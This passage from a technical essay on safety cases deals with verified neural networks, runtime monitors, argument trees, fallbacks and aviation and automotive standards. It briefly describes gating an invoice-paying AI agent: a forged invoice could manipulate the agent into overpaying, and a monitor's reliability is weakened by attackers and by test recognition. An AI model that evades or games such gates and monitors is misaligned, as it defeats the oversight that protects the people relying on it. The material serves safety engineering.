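One of Gopinath's examples shows how much depends on the rule. Two agents share a budget of 10, and the supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2 with the supervisor's signature. The second is then permitted to act alone and spends 6. The gate allows this because the total of 8 is within the budget, although the supervisor would not have signed it. The theorem still holds because it guarantees only that the total stays within 10.

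Gopinath writes that a checked step "does not supply a legitimate specification, establish its environmental premises, or replace" a wider safety argument. The theorem covers the gate as specified and doesn't show that every real action of a deployed agent passes through it. Engineers can't infer from the absence of a monitor alarm that a proof's assumptions hold, unless they have established that the monitor is complete for that purpose. Regular checks can't guard against an assumption that may fail suddenly just before an irreversible action.

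A safety rule on its own would also permit a system that refuses every useful task. Gopinath therefore asks for two bounds,

$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max},$$

where L_system is the set of behaviours the system can produce, L_max contains the permitted ones, and L_min contains those it must be able to produce. The right-hand inclusion excludes harmful behaviour, and the left-hand one excludes a detector that is complete only because it rejects everything. Engineers have to prove the left-hand inclusion separately for each application.

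### Uses for which the replies survive

The three replies hold best when a model acts through a narrow tool. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a gate allows a payment only if the account is on an approved list and the month's total stays within £10,000. The gate needs only one lookup and one comparison, so engineers can prove that it applies the rule correctly, and no wording of an invoice can change the result. A rejected payment waits for an employee, which usually causes only a delay. Engineers can also test the gate without the model, and a new version of the model doesn't invalidate the results.

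The agent can still make bad decisions within the gate's limits. A forged invoice could persuade it to overpay an approved supplier, but the loss can't exceed £10,000 a month. This limit holds only if the agent has no other way to pay, the approved accounts belong to the suppliers, and nobody can change the list without permission. The gate must also track the monthly total, since a limit of £500 on each payment would still allow a hundred such payments.

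Outputs that a machine can check are another good case. A proof kernel can check a mathematical proof however the model produced it, and a verifier can do the same for software that comes with a specification and a proof. A plan for a power grid is harder to check, because comparing it with the limits on each line requires a reliable forecast of demand. Zheng and colleagues draw a similar boundary for vehicles and robots. They recommend using large models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles" and concentrating formal proofs on components whose correctness engineers can specify and check independently.

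The invoice agent may also write emails to suppliers. A program can confirm that the recipient is on the approved list, but it can't use a fixed rule to decide whether the message is misleading. The company therefore needs a person or another model to judge the text. The evidence that this judgement is reliable is a measured miss rate, which attackers and test recognition make harder to trust.

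## The claims a safety case must still defend

Anyone seeking approval for the invoice agent or the braking car must argue that the whole system, including its fallback, is safe. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this argument, called a safety case, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The regress argument started from three claims, about the network, the detector and the fallback. Once engineers account for real sensors, delays, shared parts and software updates, they have eight claims to defend.

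| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The proved property makes the whole system safe | Hazard analysis and trials of the complete system | A crash in which the network satisfied the property |
| The verifier is right, and the system runs the network it checked | A second verifier, and a matching digital fingerprint of the network file | An input in V on which the installed network violates the property |
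| The detector accepts only inputs in V | A proof if V is written down, otherwise trials | One accepted input outside V |
| The sensors measure the real condition well enough | Trials against a more accurate instrument | Errors that exceed the margin more often than the case allows |
| The alarm comes early enough | Worst-case timing from sensor to fallback | A correct alarm that leaves too little time |
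| The fallback is safe from every state in which an alarm can occur | A proof or trials that start from those states | A crash after a timely alarm |
| Shared causes rarely defeat two safeguards at once | Separate sensors, and tests with deliberate faults | Joint failures more often than the case allows |
| All this stays true after updates and changes in use | Retesting after each change, and data from the fleet | A change that invalidates an earlier result |

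Here the claim about the detector concerns only the readings it receives, and the claim about sensors covers whether those readings match the road.

Engineers can easily overlook the claim that the proved property makes the system safe, because neither the verifier nor the detector checks it. Suppose the proof for the braking car assumed a level road. On a 6 percent downhill slope with friction of 0.7, the car needs about 72 metres to stop from 30 m/s, but the network starts braking 66 metres from the obstacle. The car hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h, even though the proof was valid, the friction estimate was exact and the detector worked as specified. The engineers can find this gap only by thinking to consider slopes or by testing the car on one.

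An update can also break the claim about sensors without changing the network. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A friction estimator with this fault would treat 30 degrees Fahrenheit, just below freezing, as a warm 30 degrees Celsius, and might mistake ice for wet asphalt. The results of all the earlier friction trials would no longer apply to the car.

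### The braking car's argument as a tree

An argument tree divides a claim into smaller ones until each has its own support. In the tree below, "proved" means a mathematical proof supports the claim, "measured" means trials or observations do, and "judged" means an expert has to decide. The numbers are invented and show crashes per million journeys. Of those million, 1,000 include a slippery road and 10,000 involve the fallback. The tree counts every missed or late detection as a crash and leaves out speed, which the car measures almost directly.

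- The car brakes in time on all but about 11 of a million journeys.
  - The network brakes in time when it has control.
    - On every road in V, the proved property is enough to stop the car. (Judged, no number)
    - The verifier is right, and the car runs the network it checked. (Proved, no number)
    - The detector's program rejects every friction estimate below 0.8. (Proved, no number)
    - On tested surfaces, the detector misses at most 1 slippery journey in 10,000. (Measured, 0.1)
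    - Untested surfaces make up at most 1 slippery journey in 100. (Judged, 10)
  - The fallback keeps the car safe when it takes over.
    - The alarm comes too late on at most 1 slippery journey in 1,000. (Measured, 1)
    - The fallback crashes at most once in 100,000 takeovers. (Measured, 0.1)
    - One fault disables both the detector and the fallback on at most 1 journey in 10 million. (Judged, 0.1)
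  - No later change makes any of these claims false. (Judged, no number)

The numbers add up to 11.3, and untested surfaces account for 10 of that. The tree counts every miss as a crash, so a shared cause needs a separate entry only if it disables the detector and the fallback together, as a power failure in the brake computer would.

Doubling the trials on known surfaces would only reduce the total from 11.3 to 11.25. The engineers would do better to find out how common the untested surfaces are. If they examined 30,000 randomly chosen slippery journeys and found no surface missing from their list, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 slippery journeys involve such a surface. The largest number in the tree would then fall from 10 to 0.1 and would rest on a measurement. However, they couldn't use the car's own estimator to pick out the slippery journeys, because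 the journeys that matter most are the ones it got wrong.

This ranking also depends on a very good fallback. To support a limit of one crash in 100,000 takeovers, engineers need about 300,000 takeovers without a crash, ten times as many trials as the detector needed. The fallback in the earlier example, which crashed once in 1,000 takeovers, would add 10 crashes here, as many as the untested surfaces do.

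Four of the claims have no number, because a proof or a model is right or wrong for every car at once. An assessor can only say how much doubt remains. If the doubt is 2 percent for the model of tyres and slopes and 3 percent for later changes, the chance that the figure of 11.3 is wrong altogether may be as high as 5 percent. The manufacturer should report that doubt alongside the figure rather than average the two.

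### Looking for reasons why the case might be wrong

The tree shows that the manufacturer should watch for unfamiliar surfaces, which its engineers might not otherwise have monitored. According to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, engineers often monitor whatever data are available or rely on their own judgement about what matters. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy instead derive the monitors from the safety case. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, engineers ask what could make it false during use. They then decide which observation would reveal this and what value should trigger a review.

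The worked example is a self-driving car's object detector. One claim is that the test cases represent the conditions in which the car will drive. The corresponding monitor measures things like light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images, and triggers a review when they fall outside the range of the test images. Some other monitors are administrative. Engineers review the case if more than six months have passed since a camera's last calibration, or if someone changes a sensor or a processor after the tests.

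After a trigger, engineers look for every part of the argument that the finding could affect. They then either explain in the safety case why it does no harm or take action, such as limiting the car's speed or grounding the fleet.

The braking car's monitor for unfamiliar surfaces would itself be an out-of-distribution detector, and it would miss some unfamiliar surfaces. But a weak monitor can still be useful, because the manufacturer only has to discover a new surface once. Suppose the monitor detects an unfamiliar surface 10 percent of the time. If the fleet meets that surface 100 times and the detections are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The same monitor would be useless for deciding whether one car should brake. It also wouldn't help if it always missed that surface, and some cars may crash before the first detection.

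The review triggers must also allow for chance variation. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest a review when the rate of missed pedestrians exceeds the rate in testing by 10 percent. If a fleet is expected to miss four pedestrians in a reporting period, chance alone will push the count past that trigger about 37 percent of the time. With 400 expected misses, this happens only about 2 percent of the time. The manufacturer also needs a source other than the car's own detections to learn that a pedestrian was there, because a car that fails to detect someone has no record of the failure.

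Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a *defeater*. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, developers look for defeaters while they are still writing the case, partly to counter their tendency to favour evidence that supports the case. A defeater can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from one to the other. The developers investigate each defeater and record what they find. They may be able to refute it, or they may have to change the system or weaken the claim.

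Some defeaters remain unresolved, and Bloomfield and Rushby call these *residual doubts*. Somebody has to decide explicitly whether the risk from each is acceptable, and the safety case should record that decision. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the case should be strong enough that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

The regress argument is a defeater for the claim that the braking car's detector never accepts a slippery road. Trials can't refute the argument, so the developers should weaken the claim to a stated miss rate on stated surfaces. The objection that nobody has proved the detector complete then becomes a more specific one that they can test, for instance that nobody has tried the detector on slush over painted road markings. In the tree, the untested surfaces account for nearly 90 percent of the estimated crashes, so the developers couldn't reasonably accept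 them as a small residual doubt.

### A flight test with three safeguards

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, applied a formal hazard analysis to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation beside one flown by a human pilot. The first safeguard would change the network's commands when necessary to avoid a collision or keep the aircraft inside the test area. The second would monitor quantities such as airspeed and roll rate, and return control to a safety pilot if they exceeded set limits. The third, the safety pilot, could take over at any time.

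Engineers use the method, known as STPA, to look for accidents that can arise from commands and feedback between the parts of a system, including people. A command can be dangerous if it comes in the wrong situation, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration, or if it doesn't come at all. Engineers can therefore find hazards that exist even when every component works as designed, such as the wrong limit in the Flight 903 monitor.

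Before the detailed analysis, Hobbs and colleagues listed 14 scenarios that could lead to one or more of six hazards. A loss of GPS could lead to three of the hazards, including aircraft flying too close together and leaving the permitted airspace. The first safeguard, which they describe as completely independent of the network, computes the distance between the aircraft from their positions. If the safeguard and the network both get those positions from GPS, a loss of signal affects both.

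The list also includes the safety pilot, whose distraction, overwork, disorientation or blackout from high acceleration could contribute to five of the six hazards. A violent manoeuvre by the network could in principle make a human takeover necessary and also leave the pilot unable to respond. A safety case that counts the pilot as a separate safeguard has to rule this out, perhaps by showing that the second safeguard reacts before the acceleration becomes dangerous.

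The analysis includes timing in its definition of safety. A wingman may be at the permitted distance from the other aircraft but approaching too fast to avoid a collision. The first safeguard therefore has to keep the aircraft in states from which it can still avoid a collision. A safeguard for the braking car would have to check whether the car can still slow down in time, as well as whether the road is slippery now.

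Hobbs and colleagues also assume that one detector, made up of people, is complete. They expect the pilots or the ground crew to notice any unforeseen conditions and end the test. This is reasonable because the test they describe limits what the aircraft can encounter. The manoeuvres are planned and flown in daylight and good weather, with no other traffic nearby except perhaps a photography aircraft. The maker of a car for public roads can't limit what the car encounters in this way.

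### What standards and regulators ask for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) deals with this kind of architecture directly. It is a standard for drones that contain a complex function, such as a neural network, that developers haven't assured by the usual methods. The designer works out two sets of situations. D_monitor contains those in which at least one monitor is assured to detect misbehaviour, and D_recovery those in which at least one fallback is assured to keep the aircraft safe or restore the function. The system covers only the overlap:

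$$D_{\text{system}} = D_{\text{monitor}} \cap D_{\text{recovery}} .$$

Suppose the braking car's detector recognises wet ice with a friction coefficient of 0.05. With a fallback that slows it to 40 km/h, the car would still need about 126 metres to stop on the ice, almost twice the 66 metres it is supposed to need. Wet ice would be in D_monitor but not in D_recovery, so the system wouldn't cover it.

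The designer must ensure that the aircraft uses the system only within this overlap. This requires a coverage claim of the same form as the one the detector was introduced to weaken. The claim is easier to defend if the overlap is larger than V, for instance because it includes ice that the detector recognises and the fallback can handle, but someone still has to argue that the aircraft will never meet a situation outside the overlap.

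Designers must also quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, including the delays NHTSA asked Tesla about. They have to check incoming data for consistency, detect failures in the safeguards, and prevent dangerous jolts when control switches. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and avoiding rapid switching between the network and the fallback. A safety assessment of the aircraft determines the level of assurance each safeguard needs.

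The standard allows developers to upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This makes sense because the safeguards must keep the aircraft safe whatever the complex function does. Developers who use an envelope detector would benefit less, because a new network needs a new proof.

European guidance is less settled. In June 2026 the EU's aviation safety agency released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA's consultation page still lists the document as proposed. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the document's opening chapters, describes an independent oversight system that would replace a watchful human. Certifying such a system would raise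 the practical question of who verifies it.

Torens and Gupta (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, write that certification guidance requires environmental conditions to be supervised during operation. They also list a check that operating conditions match the training distribution, but passing it doesn't show that an input is in V. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting many of its objectives, so developers have to find their own.

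A joint European and American standard for AI in aviation may settle more of this. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists its planned publication date as the end of 2026. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have already written a full certification argument for a Safety Net and matched its evidence to the standard's objectives.

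UL 4600 requires a safety case for self-driving vehicles. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that older car standards address hardware and software failures and functional deficiencies, but aren't sufficient for higher levels of automation. UL Standards & Engagement gives the example of a sensor covered in mud. The manufacturer has to explain how the vehicle would respond and what its fallback is, state the timing it assumes, and give the evidence that supports its answer. The argument must hold for the first version of the vehicle and for each software update.

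A manufacturer could meet all these requirements and still have a weak case. The standard, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient". Under it, design teams are expected to add items that its lists leave out, which may include slush over painted markings.

### A monitor for a safety case that may be wrong

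Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken from the safety case. They add in a footnote that "the monitor is redundant if the safety case is sound". If the case for an aircraft correctly shows that its fuel is always in the right tanks, a monitor of the fuel distribution will never detect a violation, so the reason to install one is that the case might contain a mistake.

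The braking car's safety case, by contrast, depends on the detector whenever the road is slippery, because the manufacturer sells the car for use on ice, where no proof covers the network. Aircraft guidelines allow a similar reliance on monitors. Littlewood and Rushby note that a system needing Level A, the highest level of assurance, can combine a main channel developed only to Level C with a Level A monitor. The monitor makes up for weaker evidence about the main channel, so it needs strong evidence of its own, and the regress argument applies in full to any detector or monitor used this way.

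The same detector would be redundant in a car that drove only on a dry test track, where staff measured the friction every morning. The safety case would be sound without it, so an incomplete detector would not make any claim in the case false, and the regress argument would not apply.

A redundant monitor is still only worth having if it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause. Let q be the probability that the safety case is flawed, b the number of crashes per million journeys that the monitor would prevent if it is, and h the number that its false alarms would cause. The monitor makes the car safer on average if

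$$q \times b > h .$$

If q is 2 percent and b is 50, false alarms must cause fewer than one crash per million journeys. A monitor that makes the car brake suddenly might exceed this limit.

A monitor that only reports to the engineers passes this test much more easily. For example, the car could record every hard stop and compare the stopping distance with the safety case's prediction. Gentle braking doesn't show how much grip is left. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each made one hard stop a month would give the engineers 100,000 comparisons a month, and a false alarm would take them an afternoon's work. Stops on a 6 percent downhill slope would consistently take about 72 metres instead of the predicted 66. The engineers would then discover, ideally before a crash, that they had assumed a level road in their proof. A second program that compared the friction estimate with 0.7 would never reveal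 this, however thoroughly they had verified it.
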